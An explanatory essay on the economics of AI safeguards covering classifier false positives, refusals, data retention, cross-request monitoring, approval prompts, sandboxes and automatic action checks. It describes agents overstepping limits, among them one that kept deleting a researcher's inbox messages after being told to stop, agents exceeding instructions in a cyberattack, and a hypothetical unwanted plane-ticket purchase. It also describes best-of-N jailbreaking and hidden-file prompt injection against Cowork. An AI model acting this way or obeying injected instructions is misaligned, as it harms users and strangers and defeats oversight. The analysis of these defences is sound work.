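Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a much larger safety margin than any of its earlier models. In biology and chemistry, its classifiers had previously blocked only a narrow set of questions related to weapons. Anthropic said at the launch that it was no longer certain this was enough, partly because models had become better at real scientific work. It therefore made Fable 5's filters cover most requests in both subjects.

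False positives are less disruptive when a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8 at launch, can answer in Fable 5's place. A student with a simple question will probably get an equally good answer from it. False positives are more disruptive for someone with a problem that only Fable 5 can solve, and for a business customer that has not set up the switch to a weaker model.

According to Anthropic, the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took this figure, which includes correct flags and counts whole sessions that may contain many requests, to be a false positive rate of roughly 5%. If each session had 100 requests and each request had an independent 0.05% chance of being flagged, the filters would interrupt 4.9% of sessions. The launch figure therefore can't be compared directly with the 0.05% from the earlier trial, or used to work out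 how often Fable 5 blocked harmless requests.

In a small outside test, the *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a pseudonymous tester used Claude Code to give Fable 5 120 multiple-choice questions from a standard exam set. The filters blocked 43 of them (36%), while Opus 4.8 answered all 120.

| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
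| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology, so the results mostly show the biology filter working as the company had set it. The tester instead concluded that it was misfiring, because it blocked school biology more often than virology. The overall rate of 36% depends on the tester's choice of subjects and is a poor guide to ordinary use. The test was also done at a single point in time, with only 15 questions per subject.

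Journalists had similar results. In tests by The Verge and Business Insider, described by Silicon Canals, questions about mitochondria, mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms went to the weaker model. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling, part of the Gates Foundation, reported that the filter triggered at the start of new Claude Code sessions, even when the only input was "Hello". The cause may have been something in the researcher's project files, which the classifiers also check.

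Security workers also complained. The practitioner in SecurityBrief said that terms central to routine defensive work, such as CVEs (the standard labels for publicly known software flaws), frequently triggered the switch to Opus 4.8. All 15 computer security questions in the outside test got through, but those were about concepts, while the complaints were about practical tasks. Anthropic lists fixing known flaws as benign, so at least some of these blocks were mistakes by its own standards.

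Anthropic acknowledged many users' complaints that the safeguards were too broad. For a while, the security filter became even stricter. When Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July, it added a classifier that stopped the bypass from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

Similar complaints began before Fable 5. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* counts over 30 reports in April 2026 of Claude Code flagging apparently harmless content in areas including software development and structural biology. That is a tiny number for a widely used product, although most people who encounter a false positive presumably don't report it.

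A developer can reduce false positives by making the classifier less strict, which lets more harmful requests through, or by improving its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which takes time. Anthropic mainly describes the second approach for its August update to the biology filter. Over several weeks, staff rewrote the constitution to describe permitted uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could then help with everyday matters such as symptoms and lab results, and give healthcare professionals more support with clinical tasks.

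The 85% cut in diverted biology requests implies that, two months after launch, Anthropic was willing to allow roughly that share of the requests it had blocked before the update. Anthropic adds that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and dual-use professional research, but doesn't say how many harmful requests either version misses. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the update reduced safety.

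### Do refusals drive customers away?

How much a false positive harms the developer depends on what users do next. Model outputs are partly random, so the same model will sometimes refuse a request and sometimes answer an almost identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used old chat logs to compare how often users sent another message in the two cases.

The study covered 15 models, some of them on two sets of logs. Thirteen combinations of model and logs had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal clearly made users less likely to continue, by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The largest drop was 17.4 points, for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, compared with 9.8 points for the January 2024 version.

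People who send risky requests tend to leave early whether or not the model answers, so simply comparing users who did and didn't get a refusal would have been misleading. For a model called Koala, the raw difference between the two groups was 21 points, but it shrank to 3 after Kireyev accounted for the content of the requests.

These effects are fairly modest, and a narrow filter produces few refusals. In the weapons example, even a 17.4-point drop would cut short only about 870 conversations a day, out of 10 million requests. A filter as broad as the one Fable 5 had at launch could have a much larger effect, at least among biologists. But Kireyev's data come from older models on research sites that attract enthusiasts and testers. The data also cover only requests with some sign of risk, so some of the refusals were probably right. The study measures whether people continue a conversation,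 not whether they cancel a subscription.

Pasch (2025), cited by Kireyev, analyzed about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two models' answers. Models won 8% of the time when they refused on ethical grounds, compared with 36% when they did not. This is closer to a choice of model, but the voters judged single answers and paid nothing, and Pasch did not adjust for differences between the requests that models refused and those they answered.

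Users don't seem to give a system much credit for caution. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, asked 599 people to rate an AI system over 18 exchanges. The system answered some questions correctly and some falsely, and in most versions of the experiment it declined others. Participants were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least with refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate. Explaining refusals made them more acceptable only when they were rare. Participants also didn't think a system that sometimes refused was more accurate when it did answer.

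The system in that experiment refused because it lacked information. People might be less forgiving of a refusal on safety grounds, because admitting ignorance protects the user from a wrong answer, while a weapons filter mostly protects other people.

None of these studies shows how refusals affect which model a company buys, and there seems to be no public measurement of it. Model developers could learn a good deal from their own cancellation records. Kireyev points out that a company that builds an app on somebody else's model can lose users because of refusals but usually can't change the model's refusal policy to test the effect.

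### Delay

A developer that won't sell a model without a safety layer loses revenue until the layer is ready. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, its first model of Fable 5's class, only to a limited group of security defenders and companies that maintain critical software. It said it hoped to offer similar abilities to everyone once its safeguards were strong enough, which took about two months. In the month before the wider launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards by moving staff from other teams, which took them away from what they would otherwise have built.

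Testing also takes time, though not necessarily much money. Testers spent about 1,736 hours trying to break the January 2026 classifiers, according to Cunningham and colleagues, which is less than a year's work for one person. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes in a public challenge to break the 2025 version. If testers find a weakness, the developer may have to produce new training data, retrain the classifier and test it again, and these steps are hard to do at the same time.

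A broad filter is quicker to build than a precise one. A classifier can block nearly all biology by recognising little more than the subject, but it needs detailed rules and many borderline examples to allow a question about a vaccine while blocking one about a weapon. Anthropic estimated the difference in build time for Fable 5 at weeks or months.

Suppose a model would bring in $50 million a week, and a broad filter would drive away 5% of that. Over eight weeks, launching with the filter would cost $20 million in lost sales, while holding the model back to refine the filter would cost $400 million. Even a filter that drove away half of the revenue would lose less money than waiting. The comparison changes only if the filter does lasting damage, for instance by sending customers to a competitor for good. After the launch, the filter costs $2.5 million a week, so the developer has much less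 reason to hurry the refinement than it had to hurry the release.

The broad filter thus shifts much of the delay from the developer to some of its customers. Programmers could use Fable 5 in June, except during the suspension. People with everyday health questions mostly had to wait until August, and professional drug researchers had to wait longer.

Developers can also release a safeguard sooner by hiding it from users. Fable 5 had a filter on requests about developing advanced AI, which Anthropic at first hid from the users it affected. In a statement that Willison quotes, the company said a visible safeguard takes longer to make robust because users can probe it for weaknesses, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. After protests, Anthropic made the filter visible, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that users might see more false positives while the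 company refined it.

Anthropic is the only source for its account of the delay, and outsiders can't check how long a more precise filter would have taken. The company had a reason to present an unpopular filter as a favour to its users. But its conduct fits the account, since it had kept the earlier model from the general public for two months while it worked on safeguards.

If a developer can't or won't release a model without a safeguard, the safeguard's private co-benefit *B* includes the profit from every week that it brings sales forward. That profit can easily exceed the cost of computing and false positives. A government, an insurer or a large customer could require a safeguard before release from a developer that, unlike Anthropic, doesn't require one of itself.

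## Why business customers resist monitoring

Large customers can also push a developer to weaken a safeguard, and in 2026 many of them objected to monitoring. A developer can compare requests over time only if somebody stores them, and a business's requests may contain patients' records, merger plans or what a client told a lawyer in confidence.

### Misuse that no single request reveals

A request filter checks each exchange as it happens and can then discard it, so it misses misuse spread across exchanges that each look harmless. In Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access or what security tools can detect. A network administrator could have good reasons to ask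 either question.

Suppose one account in a million belongs to an attacker, and attackers are 20 times as likely as other users to ask each of five such questions. The chance that an account belongs to an attacker is then about 1 in 50,000 after one of the questions, 14% after four and 76% after all five. If monitoring software discards each question after checking it, its estimate after the fifth is still 1 in 50,000. The calculation assumes that innocent users who ask one of the questions are no more likely than other innocent users to ask the rest. That is wrong for security professionals, who may ask all five in a morning, so a real monitor needs more evidence.

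Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will work. If each variation has a 1% chance of getting past the filter, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of at least one success. A developer could catch a clumsy version of this attack by counting the blocked requests from each account, without keeping their text. It needs the text to catch an attacker who spreads the variations over many accounts, or an attack whose steps never trigger the filter.

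Agents make such attacks easier to divide up. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's September threat report, an operation against roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

Criminals also steal the credentials of legitimate business customers and use them to access the model. Every request then comes from an account in good standing, and the main clue is a change in how the account is used. A monitor can detect this change only if it has a record of the account's past usage.

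### What zero data retention is worth

Under a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement, the developer does not keep a customer's prompts and answers after processing them. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, the company by default keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. A business needs OpenAI's approval to keep its content out of these logs, and must take responsibility for its own users' conduct. The protection does not cover features that depend on stored data, such as saved conversations and uploaded files, so a business that wants full protection must do without them. Anthropic similarly keeps files uploaded through its file-storage service until the customer deletes them, even under a ZDR agreement.

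Banks, hospitals and law firms accept these terms largely because the confidential information belongs to other people. A law firm owes confidentiality to its client and can't give up that duty to get a better model. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many regulated companies work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or reports on drug safety. The companies' own staff are trained and cleared to read this material, but an AI developer's reviewers are not. A company that lets a new supplier hold such data may also have to notify all of its customers, rewrite contracts and audit the supplier's storage.

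A developer's promise not to train models on customers' data doesn't remove the risk of storing it, since a thief can steal the stored copy and a court can demand it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that in 2025, during a copyright suit by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs it would normally have deleted, including chats users had erased. OpenAI said the order did not affect customers with zero data retention (ZDR), because it had never kept their data.

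Retaining prompts protects third parties whom an attacker might target, but it exposes others, such as patients and clients, whose secrets are in the prompts. A hospital that objects to retention is therefore defending its patients' interests as well as its own convenience.

### The dispute of 2026

On 9 June 2026, when it launched Fable 5, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. The rule changed little for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) had to turn retention on to use the new model, but they could still use older Claude models without it.

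The rule came with limits. By default, nobody at Anthropic could read the stored conversations. If an automated system flagged a conversation, one of a small group of approved reviewers could read it, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* reports that Anthropic committed to using the data only for safety, which included reducing false positives. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days in almost all cases, but it could keep flagged content for up to two years. That exception matters more to a law firm than the 30-day limit, because work on a hacking case is both privileged and likely to trigger a security filter.

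Microsoft soon stopped its employees from using Fable 5 while its lawyers and compliance staff reviewed the rule, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*. Microsoft was reportedly worried that staff would put customers' information or other confidential material into the model. This is weak evidence of how much the rule itself cost Anthropic, because Microsoft sells competing AI tools and was already cancelling employees' Claude Code licences and moving its programmers to its own product.

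The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, had no such rival product. It declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions. The questions are useful only while developers haven't seen them, so even a small chance of a leak put a lot at risk.

In a mid-August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would be unpopular and posed "real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)", but still called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks that span many requests.

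OpenAI did not follow, and its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, published on 19 August 2026, confirmed that eligible businesses could have ZDR with its most advanced models. The post also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for finding patterns across requests without letting OpenAI's staff read them. It said that using some recent models had required customers to let their provider keep sensitive content, and that this conflicted with many organisations' obligations.

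Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic would soften its rule. On 1 September, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), in which the customer stores the data. It had consulted more than 100 customers, including a group of security chiefs from the largest US banks. Consulting that many companies takes longer than a fortnight, so OpenAI's preview can't have prompted the plan. The preview may have hurried the announcement or affected the terms Anthropic offered in the meantime.

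Under those terms, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with ZDR until EFS was ready. For these customers, Anthropic suspended the safeguard it had called essential a few weeks earlier. Its request filters still ran, but it stored no traffic that it could search for slower attacks. Anthropic's *Covered Models* limits the offer mainly to organisations' own internal applications, which keeps out anonymous members of the public. An outsider could still get in with an employee's stolen credentials, and Anthropic had cited such thefts as one of its reasons for retaining traffic.

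### How the two systems work

Suppose a bank has turned on all the features of EFS, and an employee uses Claude to search the bank's code for security flaws. The request filters check the exchange as usual. The prompt and the answer then go into the bank's own cloud account, encrypted with the bank's keys, and neither Anthropic nor the cloud company keeps a copy. Automated software examines a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, stolen credentials, and agents that exceed their instructions. If it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or answers. The bank's security team collects the case, looks up the conversations in its records and decides what to do.

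Private Safety Processing, or PSP, follows much the same steps, but OpenAI also receives a short signal with the type and severity of the suspected activity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the customer. The customer gets the full alert and can send OpenAI some of the conversation if it wants to appeal.

| | PSP (OpenAI) | EFS (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the text | The customer, or OpenAI in an encrypted alternative | The customer |
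| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this feature |
| What the software reads | Prompts and answers across related interactions | Prompts and answers in a rolling window |
| Who gets the alert | The customer in full; OpenAI only its type and severity | The customer |
| Who reviews it | The customer's staff; OpenAI decides on enforcement | The customer's staff |
| Who pays | The customer supplies the storage in the ZDR version | Anthropic charges no fee; the customer pays its cloud company for storage and data transfer |
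| Status in early December 2026 | Rolling out since 22 September | Public beta since 23 November |

Storage is probably the smallest of the customer's costs. If a bank's staff and agents produced 10 billion tokens a day, at about four bytes each, 30 days of text would come to 1,200 gigabytes. At a typical price of 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, storing it would cost about $28 a month, plus fees for reading and moving the data. One security analyst investigating alerts would cost several hundred times as much.

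Encrypting files with customer-held keys stops the developer's employees from opening them and protects them if somebody steals the disks, but the monitoring software still has to read the text to judge it. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* therefore distinguishes between data that a company's employees can't see and data that its systems can't see. These designs hide data only from employees. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* overlooks this difference when it calls the privacy of EFS "complete" and the same as under ZDR.

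A customer therefore has to trust that the software reports only what the developer promised. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, discusses ways to verify this. Confidential computing processes data in hardware sealed off from whoever operates the machine, and remote attestation gives outsiders cryptographic proof of which program is running there. Tetali lists software updates as a remaining difficulty, presumably because each new version could change what the program reveals. As of late August, neither company had published an independent audit of its design. OpenAI has since published a technical paper on PSP.

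Both systems reached some customers before December. OpenAI began rolling out PSP on 22 September, according to Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, and now documents it as a form of ZDR. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Expands Availability of AI Safety Monitoring With Zero Data Retention* (2026) dates the public beta of EFS to 23 November. The beta covers Anthropic's own platform and the Amazon and Google clouds; Microsoft's cloud is still to come. Eligible customers can still use the temporary ZDR arrangement, which now includes Fable 5.2. The 30-day rule remains the default for other businesses.

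Both developers can still tighten these terms. OpenAI can withdraw zero data retention (ZDR) for particular models from particular customers after written notice, and keep their content in encrypted logs on its own systems. It can also keep flagged content and have staff read it if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Even under ordinary ZDR, it keeps images that its software flags as possible child sexual abuse, which the law requires it to report. Anthropic can change or withdraw its temporary arrangement, including in response to misuse.

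### When customers investigate themselves

Under the 30-day rule, the customer gave up privacy for monitoring, and much of the benefit went to strangers. A competitor's offer of more privacy was therefore attractive even to a customer that cared about hacking victims, since one customer's switch to another developer would barely change the victims' risk. EFS restores most of that privacy and keeps the part of the safeguard that compares requests over time, which is much better for the public than if Anthropic had simply abandoned retention.

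Customers also have reasons to want monitoring. They pay for what a thief does with a stolen account, and an agent that exceeds its instructions may break into their databases before anyone else's. Banks have long watched their staff for insider threats, and according to Anthropic they now want help doing the same for agents. Wells Fargo's head of information security says in Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* that the bank helped shape EFS because its industry needs it. The endorsement comes from Anthropic's publicity, but a bank has a lot to gain from a detector whose results only it can read. Anthropic gains too, because it can sell its best models to companies that the 30-day rule had put off. This raises *B* in the rule for adopting a safeguard.

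The main loss is that nobody outside the customer's organisation now reviews what the software flags. How much this matters depends on who is misusing the model. If an outsider has stolen a bank employee's credentials, or an employee is stealing from the bank, the bank is a victim and will want to act quickly.

A company has mixed motives when its employee or agent has harmed somebody else. Suppose an agent working for a software firm breaks into a competitor's server. The firm's security team may stop it, but telling the victim could lead to a lawsuit, and telling the developer could lead it to cut off the firm's access. If the break-in produced something useful, some managers would prefer not to investigate. Anthropic's announcement of EFS describes alerts that go directly to the customer and mentions no duty to report what the customer finds. Anthropic might then never learn that its model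 had attacked someone, which it would want to know before training the next one.

The worst case is a company that criminals have set up or taken over. The attackers would then review the alerts themselves and learn from each one which behaviour to avoid. Both developers approve organisations before granting these terms, so an attacker would have to pass as a respectable business. That is a real obstacle, though a state's intelligence service could probably overcome it.

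PSP depends less on the customer's honesty because OpenAI gets a signal it can act on, but OpenAI can't see whether the signal is right. Sanchit Vir Gogia, a Greyhound Research analyst quoted in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), says the customer holds the case while the vendor holds the alert. In Gogia's view, ZDR moves investigative work to the customer without reducing it.

Professional secrecy can prevent innocent customers from sharing a conversation that would clear them, which makes a refusal to share weaker evidence of guilt than OpenAI might assume. Suppose that 5 of every 100 alerts are real, that guilty customers never share, and that four fifths of innocent customers do. The 76 who share clear themselves, leaving 19 innocent customers and 5 guilty ones, so a customer that refuses has a 21% chance of being guilty. If OpenAI cut off everyone who refused, most of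 those it punished would be innocent, and many would be law firms and hospitals bound by secrecy.

Customer-held storage may also make it harder to compare activity across customers. Anthropic justified the 30-day rule partly by the need to connect activity across accounts. An attacker who has stolen credentials from three companies can do a third of the work through each. Under EFS, the traces would be in three separate stores, under three sets of keys. Neither company's announcement explains how its software would connect the traces, though OpenAI could at least notice that three customers had produced similar signals in the same week.

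Finally, the developer loses examples it could use to improve its filters. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not train classifiers on the content it monitors under EFS. Under the 30-day rule, reviewers could use false alarms from flagged conversations to improve the filters. Banks and drug companies do much of the legitimate work that classifiers are prone to flag as dangerous, so keeping their traffic private may leave the filters less accurate on that work.

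## How individual users' incentives differ from developers'

A bank may want monitoring because a thief with an employee's password could cost it millions. A person with one subscription usually has much less to lose. If their use of a model harmed strangers, they would bear almost none of that harm themselves.

### One user's share

The safeguard in the main example costs $20 million a year and is worth $50 million a year to society. Spread over 10 million users, that is a cost of $2 and a benefit to society of $5 per user each year. Suppose the user bears the $2, through a higher price or wasted time. That would be equivalent to four needless refusals a year, at the 50 cents per refusal assumed earlier.

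If the harm would fall evenly on 340 million Americans, the user's own share of the $5 is about one and a half millionths of a cent. The safeguards on everyone else's accounts are worth about 15 cents a year to the user, who gets that protection whether or not their own safeguard is on. A self-interested user therefore switches it off and saves $2.

Users would also gain as a group from switching the safeguard off, so they couldn't fix this by agreeing among themselves. If all 10 million switched it off, they would save $20 million and take on about $1.5 million of extra risk. The other $48.5 million of risk would fall on people who don't use the model.

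Even a user who cares about strangers may do the same. AI Impacts gives the example of someone who believes that AI lawyers are gradually disempowering humanity but still hires one for $100 instead of a human for $10,000.

Users have a reason to keep a safeguard that protects something of their own as well as other people. Suppose a coding agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of destroying $5,000 worth of a user's work, and a safeguard halves that chance. The safeguard is then worth $2.50 a year to the user, who would pay $2 a year for it.

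The $5 is an average across accounts, but the value is spread differently for misuse than for accidents. Suppose 100 of the 10 million accounts belong to people who would use the model to hurt others. All of a misuse filter's value comes from those accounts, $500,000 from each, so an ordinary user is right that the filter on their own account protects nobody. But if users could turn the filter off, those 100 would be the first to do so, and millions of honest people might leave it on without stopping a single attack. Accidents can happen on any account, so a safeguard against them still does some good if only half of users keep it.

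### Why the developer has more at stake

Suppose an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance per user per year of seriously damaging somebody else's computer. An individual user can reasonably ignore a risk that small. But a developer with 10 million users should expect about 100 such accidents a year, which is enough for its engineers to look for patterns and its managers to set aside money.

The developer's name is also attached to all 100 accidents. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and carried on when she told it to stop. People who read about this may avoid the agent, but they have no reason to avoid the researcher. If each accident cost the developer $200,000 in lost sales, preventing all 100 would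 pay for a $20 million safeguard.

The developer will often be the easiest party for courts and regulators to find, and they can deal with one company far more easily than with 10 million users, few of whom could pay for serious damage. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an early OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes a hypothetical user who asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company that built the app could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have refused to let an agent spend money, so each can blame the others. The white paper argues that at least one person or organisation should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

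A developer can also spread fixed costs across its users. A $10 million monitor costs $1 per user if there are 10 million users, while someone building one alone would pay the full amount and probably get a worse monitor. Even people at an AI company write poor rules for their own agents. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) found that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had told its coding agent, Codex, to run any command beginning with "python" without asking, which allows almost anything. One user had set it to always allow the command that starts another agent with its checks turned off.

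Under the decision rule, a developer that bears 10% of the harm values the safeguard in the main example at 50 cents per user. That is a tenth of what the safeguard is worth to society, but far more than it is worth to the user.

Developers earn money from users who dislike friction. If 10 million people pay $20 a month and a safeguard annoys 1% of them enough to cancel, the developer loses $24 million a year, which is more than the safeguard's total cost in the main example. The strangers whom the safeguard protects can't apply the same financial pressure, because they have no subscriptions to cancel. The risk of losing subscribers may therefore lead a developer to weaken a safeguard that it would have kept if it had considered only lawsuits, bad publicity and computing costs.

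### How people treat approval prompts

Developers have published a good deal about how users respond to friction from approval prompts in coding agents. These prompts mainly protect the user's own files, so users have a much better reason to keep them than to keep a weapons filter. Many get rid of them anyway. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and that 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do almost anything on a computer. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written rules approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice allows nearly everything.

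Turning off an agent's permission prompts may be quite rational for a user. Suppose a programmer who earns $50 an hour gets 100 prompts a day and spends five seconds on each. Over 240 working days, that time costs about $1,700. Suppose also that the agent has a 10% chance each year of proposing a command that would do $20,000 of damage. If the programmer catches 13.6% of dangerous commands, as the paid testers in Anthropic's study did, the prompts save an average of $272 a year. Spending 30 seconds on each prompt would cost $10,000 a year and save at most $2,000 on average.

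Users also become less attentive as prompts accumulate. In the same study, the testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Shavit and colleagues had foreseen that approvals could become a "rubber stamp", and mention minimum review times as a possible remedy. But a minimum makes each prompt take longer, which gives users another reason to turn prompts off.

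*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and people's files, and finds that the way users reviewed the agent's actions was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (some reports fall into both groups). Some prompts are nearly impossible to judge. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, looks routine but doesn't show what is in the script. These reports don't show how often automatic approval works out well.

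People do object when a question seems worth their time. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts, although they may reject many of those plans because they are poor rather than dangerous.

Experienced users move from approving each step to supervising the work. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions behind them did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Supervising this way is a sensible way to catch an agent that is slowly going astray. It doesn't help much against a single command that deletes a database, because the damage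 is done before anyone can interrupt.

### From prompts to sandboxes and automatic checks

Developers have responded with safeguards that need less of the user's attention. One is the sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. Anthropic introduced sandboxing for Claude Code in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). The sandboxed agent can read files and change those in its own workspace, but it can't use the network by default. Sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

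Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, uses stricter isolation because most of its users couldn't judge whether a shell command is safe. It runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that can reach only the folders the user has chosen. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine, so a hijacked agent can't steal them.

Sandboxes have gaps. Cowork has to communicate with Anthropic to work, so its sandbox let that traffic through. Someone outside the company showed that instructions hidden in a file could make the agent upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. Anthropic has since closed this gap. A sandbox also makes an agent less useful, since tasks that need the internet or the rest of the computer take extra configuration.

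The other replacement is an automatic check. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent freely read files and edit those inside the project, while a classifier examines shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere. It works in two stages, like Anthropic's request filters: the first wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and the second cuts this to 0.4%. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that a persuasive excuse can't affect the result. If a user asks the agent to clean up old branches (separate versions of a program's code) and it tries to delete the copies on a shared server, the classifier blocks the deletion because the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

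Codex has a similar system called Auto-review, in which a separate agent judges any action that would leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and asked the user after three. Manual approval would have interrupted people 720 times.

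Both checks miss some dangerous actions. Anthropic's missed about nine (17%) of 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions. OpenAI's missed just under 10% of artificial cases. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably worse than careful human review of every action, but few people seem to review that carefully.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode and flagged sessions are unusual, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

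The value of an automatic check also depends on the model it protects. In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company hired by Anthropic, tested agents against hidden malicious instructions. Auto-review cut the attacks' success rate against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 19% to 6%. Only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against recent Claude models with no check, so auto mode had few successful attacks left to prevent. The testers had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, which may have biased the comparison in either direction.

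Automatic checks take over most of the reviewing from users, but they largely follow the user's wishes. OpenAI's reviewer approves actions that look risky if the user has explicitly asked for them. Anthropic's classifier also takes the user's instructions into account. It won't approve sending secrets to outsiders, but a user who wants to do that can leave auto mode. These checks therefore protect users from their own agents but do little to protect strangers from a malicious user. Filters on the developer's own servers, which ordinary users can't switch off, are meant to protect strangers. This division makes economic sense, but an agent running without checks can also damage a stranger's server by accident, so users who bypass the checks put other people at risk too.

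### The precedent of infected computers

Around 2000, researchers in the economics of information security studied a similar problem. Criminals were taking over poorly protected computers and using them together to flood websites with traffic. The computers' owners might notice little more than a slow connection, while the websites' owners bore the damage. The economist Hal Varian and the security engineer Ross Anderson pointed out that somebody might happily spend $100 on software to protect their own computer, but would be unlikely to spend even $1 to stop that computer from attacking a large company. Anderson and Tyler Moore later helped develop a field of research on such cases, in which the people who could prevent a harm are not the ones who suffer it.

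One proposed remedy was to make network operators pay for attacks from their networks. Operators would then either press customers to install protection or include it in the subscription. Anthropic's decision to stop charging most subscribers for auto mode's classifier has a similar effect, although Anthropic was not required to pay for accidents.

The analogy with owners of infected computers holds for the user's private calculation, but it fails in at least three ways. One is that the owner of an infected computer was an unwitting victim, while the user of an AI model may be the attacker, in which case free security software would not help.

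In the 1990s and 2000s, the danger came from millions of machines with different owners, and somebody had to persuade each owner to act. The developer of a hosted model, by contrast, can add a filter for everyone in an afternoon, so the developer's incentive matters more than the user's. The older problem returns with open-weight models, because each person who runs one decides which safeguards to keep.

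A runaway agent is likely to harm its own user first, whereas an infected computer that attacked others often did its owner little harm. Users therefore have more reason to protect themselves from agents than they had to clean up infected computers, and their precautions also benefit strangers.

### What users say and what they do

In surveys, people say they want some protection and a lot of control. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 answers to an open question about how AI should behave, from an older survey of people in 75 countries. Only 11% of respondents mentioned guardrails. Of those, 65% wanted them, 23% opposed them and the rest had mixed feelings. However, 21% of all respondents asked for protection from danger. Some of them had other people in mind, including one who wrote "Don't help terrorists". The answers averaged 40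 words and respondents didn't have to give anything up, so the results indicate what came to mind first, not how much inconvenience people would accept.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about agents' permission requests. Of those who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time and 20.6% said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the point of being faster.

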